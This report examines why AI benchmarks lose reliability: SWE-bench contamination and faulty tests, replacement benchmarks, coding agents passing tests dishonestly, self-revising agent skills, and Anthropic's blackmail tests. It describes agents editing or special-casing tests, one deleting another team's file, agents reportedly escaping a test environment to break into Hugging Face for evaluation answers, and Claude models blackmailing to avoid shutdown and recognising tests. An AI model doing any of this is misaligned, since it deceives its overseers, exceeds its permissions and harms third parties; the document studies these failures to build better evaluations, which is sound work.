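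OpenAI then built an automated interrogation. Its GPT-5 model questioned three others: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, the process had four steps:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier and description, the original repair and the tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and it could change its approach after each reply.
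3. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained.
4. If the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer in its questions.

OpenAI's staff also read the strong examples the company published. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the condition that Django's developers had added to fix one issue when given a short extract of that issue. Gemini produced the corrected rule for valid usernames from only the task's identifier.

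The published example for Claude is less convincing than the Django examples, which contain code that exists only in the repaired version. Opus 4.5 recited a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy project, but the repair had deleted those lines. They were part of the old code, which every model receives when it takes the test. Claude had clearly memorised some of Astropy, but this doesn't show that it knew the repair.

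This method can detect contamination but can't rule it out, because a model may benefit from having seen a repair even if it can't recite it. OpenAI says it found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it didn't publish the number of contaminated tasks or an estimate of how many points they added, so the audit doesn't show how much of the 80.9% came from leaked answers.

### Two faults in opposite directions

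Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so together they can give a weaker model the same score as a stronger one. Suppose one model can fix 90% of ordinary issues and has seen none of the answers. It solves 376 of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI's audit didn't find a flaw and none of the 82 flawed ones, for a score of 75%. A second model can fix only 80% of ordinary issues but has seen the answers to half of the flawed tasks. It solves 334 of the 418 tasks and 41 of the flawed ones, which also gives it a score of 75%, although a customer would find it noticeably worse on new code.

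Leaked answers help most on flawed tasks because they supply the details missing from the description. Passing one of these tasks may therefore be better evidence of contamination than of skill.

Scores kept rising after OpenAI retired the test. Agentpedia gives Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5 as 95.0%, while CodingFleet gives 93.9%. On either figure, Fable 5 must have passed more than 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. The score alone doesn't show whether it had seen the answers, whether it had become good at guessing what a project's developers would write, or whether the reviewers had been too quick to call some tasks nearly impossible.

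The effect on safety decisions depends on whether contamination raises a model's score more than flawed tests lower it. If the score is too high, the model's maker may add safeguards too early. A score that is too low is worse when the test measures dangerous capabilities, because the maker may underestimate the model and add safeguards too late.

The good record of reused tests on Kaggle and ImageNet offers little reassurance about SWE-bench Verified, because developers on those earlier tests were mostly reacting to scores, not training on the answers. Each company chooses its own training data, so contamination can differ between companies and change the ranking as well as the scores.

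### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that companies switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to CodingFleet. A typical repair changes 107 lines across about four files, compared with four lines in one file for Verified.

Scale AI divided the tasks into three parts. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects whose licences discourage companies from using the code in commercial products. Another 858 come from similar projects, but Scale AI holds them back so that it can later check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. The last 276, the commercial part, come from the private code of start-ups, and Scale AI publishes scores for them but not the code.

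At launch, the best model solved 23.3% of the public tasks, and no model reached 20% on the commercial ones. The gap may exist because models had seen some of the public code, or because the start-ups' code was harder.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.3% |

A model should do worse on repairs that are more than 20 times as long, so the two Opus 4.5 scores reported in Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* don't justify its conclusion that half of the model's apparent skill was "leakage". The table also shows the gap falling from 35 points to about 15 as models improved, which fits a difference in difficulty at least as well as it fits leakage.

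SWE-bench Pro's main weakness turned out to be its grading. In May 2026 Datacurve, which had built a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, compared the two. It drew 30 tasks at random from each, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each patch worked. VentureBeat reports that Pro's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

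If those rates are right, a pass on Pro multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about nine, compared with about 330 on DeepSWE. A model that solved every task correctly would score only 76% on Pro.

Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to The Decoder, so either the error rates are wrong or models had learned to meet some of the unstated requirements. The rates are imprecise because Datacurve's 900 attempts per benchmark covered only 30 tasks, and an unfair test tends to reject correct patches from every model. With 30 tasks, a measured rate of 24% is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 39%. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result.

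OpenAI's own audit soon supported the main finding. Verdent, a maker of coding tools, dates the audit to 8 July 2026, less than five months after OpenAI had recommended Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks classed as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

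This time OpenAI also looked for lenient tests. The engineers found that 9.4% of all public tasks had tests that could accept an incomplete repair, while the agents flagged 4.1%. Contamination was a smaller problem than on Verified. OpenAI's earlier check had found some leaks in Pro, but no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. The switch to Pro had therefore reduced contamination, but the problem of faulty tests was at least as bad.

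Meanwhile, scores on the public part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 of them.

### Which tests companies used in late 2026

By autumn 2026, OpenAI's launch results no longer included SWE-bench. The coding table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE 1.1, FrontierCode 1.1, a coding index from the firm Artificial Analysis and a private set of database tasks. In November, OpenAI cited FrontierCode 2.0 for GPT-6.2, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

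Anthropic had already moved in the same direction. It still reported both SWE-bench scores for Fable 5 but highlighted the model's result on FrontierCode, which checks whether code meets the standards of a well-run project. For the company's next launch, *Introducing Claude Opus 5* emphasized Frontier-Bench for coding.

The main drawback of replacing tests so quickly is that scores can't be compared over time. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a score of 43.5% for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 3.0. OpenAI's table lists 52.6% for the same model on version 4.0. A reader who missed the change of version could think the model had improved by nine points.

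DeepSWE is the most direct replacement for SWE-bench. Epoch AI, a research group, says it has 113 tasks on 91 open-source projects. Datacurve had people write the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models can't have learned them from the projects' code. Hand-written tests check how the program behaves and don't require a particular implementation.

This solves the two problems that ended the use of SWE-bench, at least for now, but writing tasks carefully is expensive and the test has only 113 of them. The standard error for a score of 74% is about four points, so the scores OpenAI gives for models from three companies (74.1%, 73.8%, 73.7% and 72.7%) are too close to rank with any confidence. Vellum, a software company, makes the same criticism of OpenAI's claim to have the best coding model. OpenAI also reports each model's highest score at any effort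 setting, which slightly favours a model that has had more attempts.

Outsiders have done little to confirm that the 113 tasks are original. *Auditing DeepSWE* checked one of them and found no sign of it in the project's code or discussions.

### Three ways to keep answers out of training

The simplest defence against contamination is to use questions newer than the model's training data. LiveCodeBench, introduced in 2024, collects programming contest problems with their publication dates, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems that appeared after its training ended. Jain and colleagues, who built it, found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards, which suggests that the models had seen some of the earlier ones. SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, applies the same idea to GitHub issues. It collects new tasks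 automatically and marks a model's result as possibly contaminated if the tasks are older than the model.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have read about those flaws, so it checked the score with a second set of questions, built from flaws dated June to August 2026.

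| Model | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. Both models did much worse on them, but we can't tell from the table whether the cause is difficulty or contamination. If a model trained before any of the flaws became public also did worse on the recent set, that would suggest those flaws are harder. However, it is difficult to find a model that old that can still exploit some of them.

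Despite this problem, the new set was more useful for comparing the two models. Astra's lead grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, and the old test could no longer show improvement.

Dated tests need a constant supply of new questions, and few may be newer than the latest model. If only 50 qualify, a score of 60% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. Collecting GitHub issues automatically provides more questions, and new questions avoid contamination, but the tests used to grade the answers come from the same kind of source as SWE-bench's and are likely to have similar flaws.

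Another approach is to write new questions that closely match the old ones. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand problems intended to be similar in content and difficulty to GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths problems. Some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k, but the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's text tended to lose more, which suggests that contamination, and not just a difference in difficulty, contributed to the drop.

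That effect is much smaller than the ExploitBench scores might suggest, and it is probably a fairer measure of contamination because the researchers took care to match the tests' difficulty. But matching is much easier for short arithmetic problems than for repairs that change 107 lines of code. A new test can also leak like the old one once its writers publish the questions, so Scale AI kept most of GSM1k private.

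Private tests give better protection, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63.9% of OpenAI's internal database tasks and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved 57.8%. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the tasks are fair or whether its developers tuned Astra to similar ones. With a public test, outsiders can at least repeat the measurement. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, describes reproducing OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 before testing other models.

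An independent holder reduces the conflict of interest, but to test a model that runs only on its maker's servers, the holder has to send the questions there. The maker doesn't receive the hidden tests, but it could keep the questions and have someone write solutions. OpenAI offers some customers an agreement not to retain their data, but the holder would have to trust OpenAI to honour it.

Private scores also reveal information each time the holder reports them. For a set of 276 tasks, the size of Pro's commercial part, the formulas used in ease.ml/ci give a single result a margin of error of about seven points with 95% confidence. After ten rounds in which the developers learn only whether their model passed, the margin widens to about 13 points. Reporting exact scores, which companies usually receive, would widen it further.

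## Coding agents and the test suites that judge them

SWE-bench Verified lost its usefulness as a benchmark over about 18 months, partly because some of its answers were in models' training data. A coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code by itself, can overfit to a test suite in minutes by rerunning the tests after each attempt and changing the program until they all pass. Researchers measured this kind of overfitting in much simpler software in 2015.

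### Repairs that satisfy only one suite

An automated program repair tool takes a faulty program and a test suite, and searches for a change that makes every test pass. GenProg, one of the best known, deletes, inserts and swaps statements at random. It keeps the variants that pass more tests, combines them and tries again. It uses the same suite to guide the search and to check whether the search has succeeded.

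In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues studied automatic repair of small programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each exercise had two test suites, one written by the instructor and one that a tool had generated from a correct solution. GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, used one suite to guide their repairs, and the researchers then tested the repaired programs on the other.

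Every repair passed all the tests it was built against. *Repairing Programs with Semantic Code Search* (Ke, Stolee and colleagues, 2015), a companion paper with two of the same authors, reports that GenProg's repairs passed an average of 68.7% of independent tests and TrpAutoRepair's passed 72.1%. These gaps of 31 and 28 points are about ten times the largest inflation that Fregonara and colleagues found when they tuned models directly on a test set. The test suites were tiny, and there are many more ways to pass a particular test by editing a program than by adjusting a handful of training settings.

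Smith and colleagues found that the repair tools were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of these tests, a repair was as likely to break one as to fix one. Repairs were better when the suite that guided them covered more of the program. The students also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

Ke and colleagues' own tool built its repairs from fragments of human-written code. These repairs passed 97.3% of the independent tests, but the tool fixed only 150 of 778 bugs. Part of the improvement may therefore come from attempting easier bugs, though it is also plausible that a fragment of sensible code is less likely to pass a test by accident.

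### Tests that contradict the task

Unlike GenProg, agents built on language models can read the tests and can often edit them. Ordinary benchmarks don't show how often agents exploit this, because an agent that passes may have done so honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by using tasks that are impossible to pass honestly.

The researchers took tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and had a language model alter the tests. For example, a task might ask for a function that doubles a number, while a test requires it to turn 2 into 5. In the "one-off" version, the model changed one expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added a contradictory copy. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept only the tasks where both the developers' real fix and the unfixed program failed the altered tests.

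The agents were told to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had broken its instructions. They could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are shorter and involve a single file. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some agents mostly edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the test cases differently from other inputs.

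The one-off passes are partly excusable. In real projects, tests often contain requirements that the description leaves out, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found, so an agent that follows the test may be doing what the developers wanted. This excuse doesn't apply to the conflicting version, because no correct program could satisfy both tests.

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways to reduce cheating:

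- **Stricter instructions.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest. On SWE-bench, a stricter prompt lowered it only from 66% to 54%.
- **Restricted access.** Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Read-only tests avoided most of that loss and prevented edits, though agents could still write code aimed at the tests.
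- **Less feedback.** Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the honest pass rate from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.
- **A way out.** When agents could end a task by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

An agent can't match a wrong answer that it has never seen, so it may still be willing to cheat even though the cheating rate on hidden tests is low.

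How much cheating affects a release decision depends on how often the agent gets stuck. Suppose an agent can solve 80 of 100 tasks without cheating, and gets a false solution past the tests on 54% of the other 20. About 91 tasks then pass, and 12% of those passes are false. If that rate were 9% instead of 54%, only about 2% of passes would be false. These figures are probably too high, because agents may cheat less on real tasks that are merely difficult than on impossible ones.

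### Cheating rates in late 2026

GPT-5 is now an old model, and the newest ones seem to behave much better. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, including one for cheating on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes interfering with the scorer, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

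Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores each of 20 models by averaging its cheating rates across the 25 scenarios. The company keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. The tracker lists a rate of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The other rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
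|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance. The differences among the models near the top are less certain, because a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario. The rates also don't show how far cheating has fallen since ImpossibleBench, because Gray Swan's tasks can be completed honestly and ImpossibleBench's can't.

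The UK's AI Security Institute found more cheating by slightly older models in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden piece of text within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, each over 475 runs. Each rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the three versions show no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs.

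Asking the models afterwards didn't work well as a check, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some cases, they may have misunderstood the rules. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, language models that monitored the agents by reading their transcripts caught 86% to 89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

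### Learning what the grader wants

If the grader in reinforcement learning sometimes accepts a bad answer, training can make the model better at producing such answers. It could also teach the model, more generally, to work out what the grader rewards and provide it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research studied snapshots of o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They trained each snapshot to believe that its grader favoured one behaviour while its users or developers favoured another, then observed which behaviour it chose. Later snapshots more often chose the behaviour they believed the grader favoured.

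This evidence comes from one model family, under training that no company would use for a finished product. Beliefs implanted by researchers also may not work like those a model picks up by itself. But the comparison is good because the snapshots differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they have had.

Holding out test questions stops a model from memorising the answers, but a model that has learned to infer what graders reward can apply that to questions it has never seen. It would then also pass a hidden suite that has the same blind spots as the training grader. Testers need some measurements that differ in kind from the training signal, such as an expert's inspection of the finished work.

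Hidden tests also need protection from the agents themselves. InternetUA mentions that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Cheating on minor tasks may be a sign of more serious problems, a view Cawley (2026) states in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some experimental evidence supports this view. InternetUA describes an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious misbehaviour.

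### Agents that rewrite their own skills

Some agents now revise their "skills" between tasks, while the underlying model stays the same. Skills are reusable instructions, tool recipes and pieces of helper code. A revision that helps with the current task can break something that earlier tasks relied on. Regression tests are designed to catch this kind of breakage, but here the agent makes the changes and nobody has written the tests.

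Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, published in November, give each skill a suite of its own. The system, SRT for short, keeps records of up to 64 past runs in which the agent used the skill. A language model turns these into eight tests with reworded inputs, of three types:

- Outcome tests check that the agent still reaches an answer that was correct before.
- Trace tests check the steps, for example that the agent still removes duplicate documents before ranking them.
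- Negative tests check that the agent doesn't repeat a mistake from a failed run.

A program decides the result where it can. Otherwise, five language-model judges vote. Each test also has a label for whether failing it is critical or only a warning.

When the agent proposes a revision, SRT runs the test suite. If every test passes, the revision goes into use. If more than half of the tests are critical failures, SRT rejects it. Otherwise, the agent sees what went wrong and gets up to three attempts to repair the revision against the same tests. Nobody can rewrite the suite until the cycle is over.

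Freezing the suite made a clear difference. The researchers counted how many of the revisions accepted after a repair did worse on held-out older tasks:

| Tests used during repair | Accepted repairs that made older tasks worse |
|---|---|
| The same frozen suite | 9% |
| New tests from past runs at each attempt | 13% |
| New tests based on the proposed revision | 24% |

Tests based on the revision are the worst choice because the revision influences the standard it has to meet. Drawing fresh tests from past runs gives a faulty revision another chance to get an easier suite that it can pass, much like rerunning a flaky test until it passes.

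Yi and colleagues tried SRT with four methods of revising skills on three benchmarks. Final accuracy on held-out older tasks averaged 52.4% with SRT and 42.6% without it. Accuracy on new tasks was one point lower with SRT, at 54.1%. In the default setup, the checks added 14% to the running time.

They also planted 300 harmful and 300 harmless revisions. SRT missed 11% of the harmful ones and rejected 8% of the harmless ones. If 10% of revisions were harmful, 1.3% of those that passed would be, which is better than the result for the suite in this report's opening example. SRT did somewhat worse on revisions that agents had actually proposed.

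The agent could overfit during the repair loop, since it sees the input that failed and the correct answer. Revisions that passed on the first try passed 91.0% of hidden variants of the tests, compared with 85.4% for those that needed three repairs, though the second group may have been harder to get right. When the correct answer was withheld from the agent, the pass rate on the hidden variants fell slightly, from 90.3% to 88.6%.

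### Renewing the suite every 50 rounds

A fixed test suite would become outdated as the agent's work changed, so SRT writes new tests every 50 rounds of revision. On one benchmark, the researchers compared this schedule with others by coverage (the share of held-out older tasks that resemble at least one test) and loss (the drop in accuracy on those tasks).

| How the suite changes | Coverage | Loss on older tasks | Added running time |
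|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 10.6 points | 11.2% |
| Only by adding tests | 81% | 8.5 points | 12.6% |
| Renewed every 50 rounds | 86% | 7.3 points | 14.0% |
| Renewed at every revision | 89% | 6.9 points | 23.5% |

Without SRT, the loss was 18.7 points, so even the suite that never changed prevented almost half of it. Renewing the suite every 50 rounds gives most of the remaining benefit with little extra work. Renewing it every ten rounds gave lower coverage than renewing it every 50, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

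After an accepted revision, the agent was more likely to do worse on tasks that the test suite didn't cover. Its performance fell on 18% of those tasks, compared with 4% of the covered ones.

Renewing the suites can also remove old protections. At the end of the experiment, the suites still covered 78% of the behaviours covered at the start. If the losses continued at the same rate, a second run of the same length would leave about 61%. When the researchers carried critical tests over from one suite to the next, 91% of the original behaviours remained covered and running time rose by only 0.6 points, which seems well worthwhile.

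Carrying tests over can also help catch damage that new tests miss. SRT discards any new test that the current version would fail, so that a badly written test can't make normal behaviour look like a fault. But if an earlier revision has already broken something, SRT will also discard a new test that would have exposed the damage. This risk resembles bio-creep in medical software. A critical test kept from the start of the process provides a fixed reference, as the original product does for medical software.

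However, old tests can preserve old mistakes. In an experiment with 60 skills, Yi and colleagues recorded faulty answers as if they were correct, then proposed the right fix. The suites blocked 31% of the fixes. That share fell to 8% when SRT dropped any outcome test that contradicted a known correct answer.

SRT is much weaker outside the cases it was designed for. It missed 47% of harmful revisions that involved irreversible actions, such as sending a message before checking it. Separate suites can also miss damage from revising several skills together. An additional joint check caught 71% of those failures for pairs of skills with a shared helper, but only 52% for groups of five.

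The researchers also replayed 204 changes that people had made to a public collection of agent skills. SRT would have rejected 16, including seven that developers later had to fix. But of the 23 changes that later needed a fix, it would have accepted 12 without requiring any repair.

### Choosing tests by planting faults

SRT derives its tests from past use. Another approach is to choose tests by how well they detect faults. In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of the code, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. A test catches the fault if it fails on that copy. A suite's mutation score is the share of faults it catches.

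Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Small but Mighty*, used this score to build test suites for agents that rewrite their own code. Their system, TeSearch, has a language model write many suites of different sizes, scores each on planted faults and on how much of the code it runs, and looks for a small suite that does well on both. They scored the final suite on planted faults kept out of the search, which guards against overfitting to the faults used in the search.

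They then tried the suites on eight parts of an open-source coding agent. GPT-5.4 wrote revisions to each part, some meant to preserve its behaviour and some to change it in a harmful way, for example by storing a value that needs to stay current. After two people checked them, 470 revisions remained.

| | The project's own tests | TeSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected, of 217 revisions that changed behaviour | 25.3% | 59.9% |
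| Rejected, of 253 revisions that preserved it | 0% | 4.0% |
| Average time per decision | 5.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

If one revision in ten changed behaviour, a revision that passed the project's own tests would still have a 7.7% chance of having done so, compared with 4.4% for one that passed a TeSearch suite. An agent that kept 50 revisions that passed TeSearch suites would still have about two unnoticed behaviour changes in its own code, and later revisions would build on them.

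The comparison also suits TeSearch in one respect, because the suites describe what the code does now and so will also reject a revision that improves its behaviour. An agent that is supposed to improve needs some way to make those changes.

A high mutation score does not prove that a test suite is good, either. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) notes that the score has no validated absolute scale. It cites earlier work in which, among suites of the same size, the score was only weakly related to how well they detected real faults, although the highest-ranked suites tended to be better than their peers. The score is therefore more useful for choosing between two suites than for deciding whether one is good enough.

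The same idea works for instructions written in ordinary language. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), one agent writes the prompt that controls a product, and another writes plausible faulty versions of that prompt. If a faulty version passes the tests, the developers know which failure the suite doesn't cover.

### Expected values filled in at run time

A fixed test usually contains the expected answer, such as £4.50 for sending a parcel to Leeds. An agent can copy that answer into the program, and the test becomes wrong when the price changes. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) avoid both problems by filling in the answer only when the test runs.

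The tests covered two skills of an IBM system that divides a company's revenue among its software applications. By default, processor use and memory each count for 40% and the number of calls for 20%. An application with 10% of the processor use, 20% of the memory and 30% of the calls would therefore get 18% of the revenue. The usage figures change constantly, so a separate script fetches them from the same live sources the agent uses, calculates the right answers without the agent's involvement and puts them into the test.

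The tests also check the agent's steps, such as whether it requested data for every server and saved its results in the right table. The researchers ran 240 trials with three models, two agent programs and two versions of the instructions for each skill. Every final figure was correct in 175 trials, but in 162 of those (92.6%) the agent departed from the intended process at least once.

Each run has around a hundred checks, and a single unnecessary call is enough for the run to count toward that percentage. Vo and colleagues don't treat all departures as equally serious, but some could still matter a lot because other parts of the system read the stored results.

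Filling in values at run time keeps the answers current, but someone still has to update the template if a supplier renames a tool or changes what it returns. The researchers reused their templates across models and instructions, but left reusing them as the tools change to future work. The live data can also change between the agent's run and the check, so a correct answer may occasionally fail.

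### Who may change the tests

Agents increasingly write both the code and its tests, and the quality of those tests varies. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 faults in code that agents had changed while working on SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agents' own tests caught 68.1% of the faults, compared with 77.1% for the benchmark's held-out tests and 45.6% for the existing tests in the files that the agents had edited. Some agents write test files that run the code without checking what it does. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim examine this problem in *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026).

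Even a test that catches every planted fault can check for the wrong behavior. If an agent misunderstands the task, it may write the same misunderstanding into the code and the test, and the test will pass. Vo and colleagues cite a study of faulty tests that language models wrote for one coding benchmark. In 89% of them, the mistake was in the expected answer.

It helps to have the tests written by a different model from the one doing the tasks. Yi and colleagues tried five models in every combination of the two roles, and all five got their worst results when they did both. When GPT-5.1 did both, its accuracies on older and new tasks added up to 115.2 points, compared with 119.9 when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the tests. Models from different companies may still miss some of the same errors.

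Who controls the suite matters as much as who wrote it. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that if a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may only mean that the evaluation now measures something else. They also describe an experiment in which researchers tampered with the benchmark that guided a self-improving agent. Some tasks used website certificates that normal security checks would reject, so the agent added a standing instruction to skip those checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

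Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) propose in *SDAD* that agents that write code should not have the authority to release it. Other agents would verify the work, and a person would approve it. The paper does not measure how well this works. In a study by Yi and colleagues, though, 18 graduate students judged whether revisions were safe. They were right 54.8% of the time when they saw only the changes and 84.6% of the time when they also saw SRT's tests. Their median time per decision fell from 95 seconds to 61.

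A team whose agents make hundreds of changes a day can't review every change closely, but it can concentrate on changes to existing tests. Editing or deleting a test can make a failing version pass, which adding a test never does. Agents could therefore add tests freely, while someone else approves every edit and deletion. Bad new tests would still cause delays by rejecting harmless changes. When Yi and colleagues reversed the verdicts of 10% of SRT's tests, SRT rejected 27% of harmless revisions, up from 8%.

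## Anthropic's blackmail tests across successive Claude models

A model can learn to pass a test of whether it would lie, sabotage or blackmail to get its way, just as coding agents can learn to pass the tests used to evaluate their code. Anthropic published such a test in 2025, and it revealed a serious fault in the Claude 4 models. Within months, the company's newest models passed almost every time. But Anthropic had trained them on similar scenarios, and they often remarked that the situation looked like a test, so the company no longer trusted the result.

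### The scenarios

In each test, a model works as an assistant in a fictional company, with a goal to pursue and access to email or other tools. In the blackmail scenario, the model learns from emails that the company is about to shut it down and that an executive involved in the shutdown is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown, object through proper channels, or threaten to expose the affair.

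Anthropic later added scenarios in which a model could sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for a serious crime. Testers call scenarios that tempt a model in this way honeypots. Anthropic calls it agentic misalignment when an AI agent does harm to advance its own goals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model, says that all the leading models in the original study, including ones from OpenAI and Google, were "surprisingly likely to engage in blackmail".

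How often a Claude 4 model misbehaved depended heavily on the scenario. Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in about 11% of 100 honeypots written by an AI model, and in over 40% of research-sabotage prompts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports an average of 22% over the three kinds of scenario. It also reports that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario called the AI something other than Claude. These rates are useful for comparing models on the same scenarios, but they don't predict how often a model would blackmail someone in real use. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had never seen Claude do anything comparable outside a test.

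### A dispute over repeated testing

The Claude 4 models were also the first that Anthropic checked for misalignment while it was still training them. In 2025 the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist objected that this made the results hard to interpret. If a company runs the same tests on successive snapshots of a model, uses the results to guide training, and releases a snapshot once it does well, the released model is certain to pass. A bad model could pass because it had memorised the tested cases, was lucky, or recognised the tests and behaved well until its release.

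A co-author of Anthropic's assessment replied that the team had relied mostly on adaptive search, in which people and AI models kept looking for new ways to make Claude misbehave, so there was no fixed list of questions for training to fit. Anthropic also hadn't tried to train away the blackmail, apart from some measures meant to improve Claude's behaviour in general. The team didn't understand why Claude was doing it, so the only specific remedy was to train on near-copies of the test, which they considered too narrow a fix.

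The co-author conceded that adaptive search only delays the problem. A company that keeps training until its best search finds nothing has still fitted its model to that search. Another member of the team said they gave less weight to tests whose results had strongly influenced training, but hadn't kept any test unused until the end. Giving less weight to those tests resembles the limit on test use in ease.ml/ci, but it doesn't involve counting how many times each test is used.

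The reply was convincing for Claude 4, at least on blackmail, because Anthropic had reported the fault but had largely not tried to fix it. The reply no longer applied to the next two models.

### Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5

Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 on scenarios closely resembling the tests. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic has not done this with any other released model.

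Both models then did extremely well. Anthropic ran about 52,000 prompts on Sonnet 4.5, which took a deceptive action in only two. The prompts were variants of three basic scenarios, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too. The results therefore can't support the conclusion that 52,000 independent situations would have supported, that the true rate is almost certainly below 0.02%. They show that Sonnet 4.5 was consistent within those scenarios, but show much less about how it would behave elsewhere.

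Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports an "almost perfect rate of desirable behavior" on the suite but withholds the full results. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it might be in a test, in all three kinds of scenario, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised the test in most other runs without saying so. Anthropic therefore didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real crisis, though a bad result would still have worried the company.

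### Evaluation awareness

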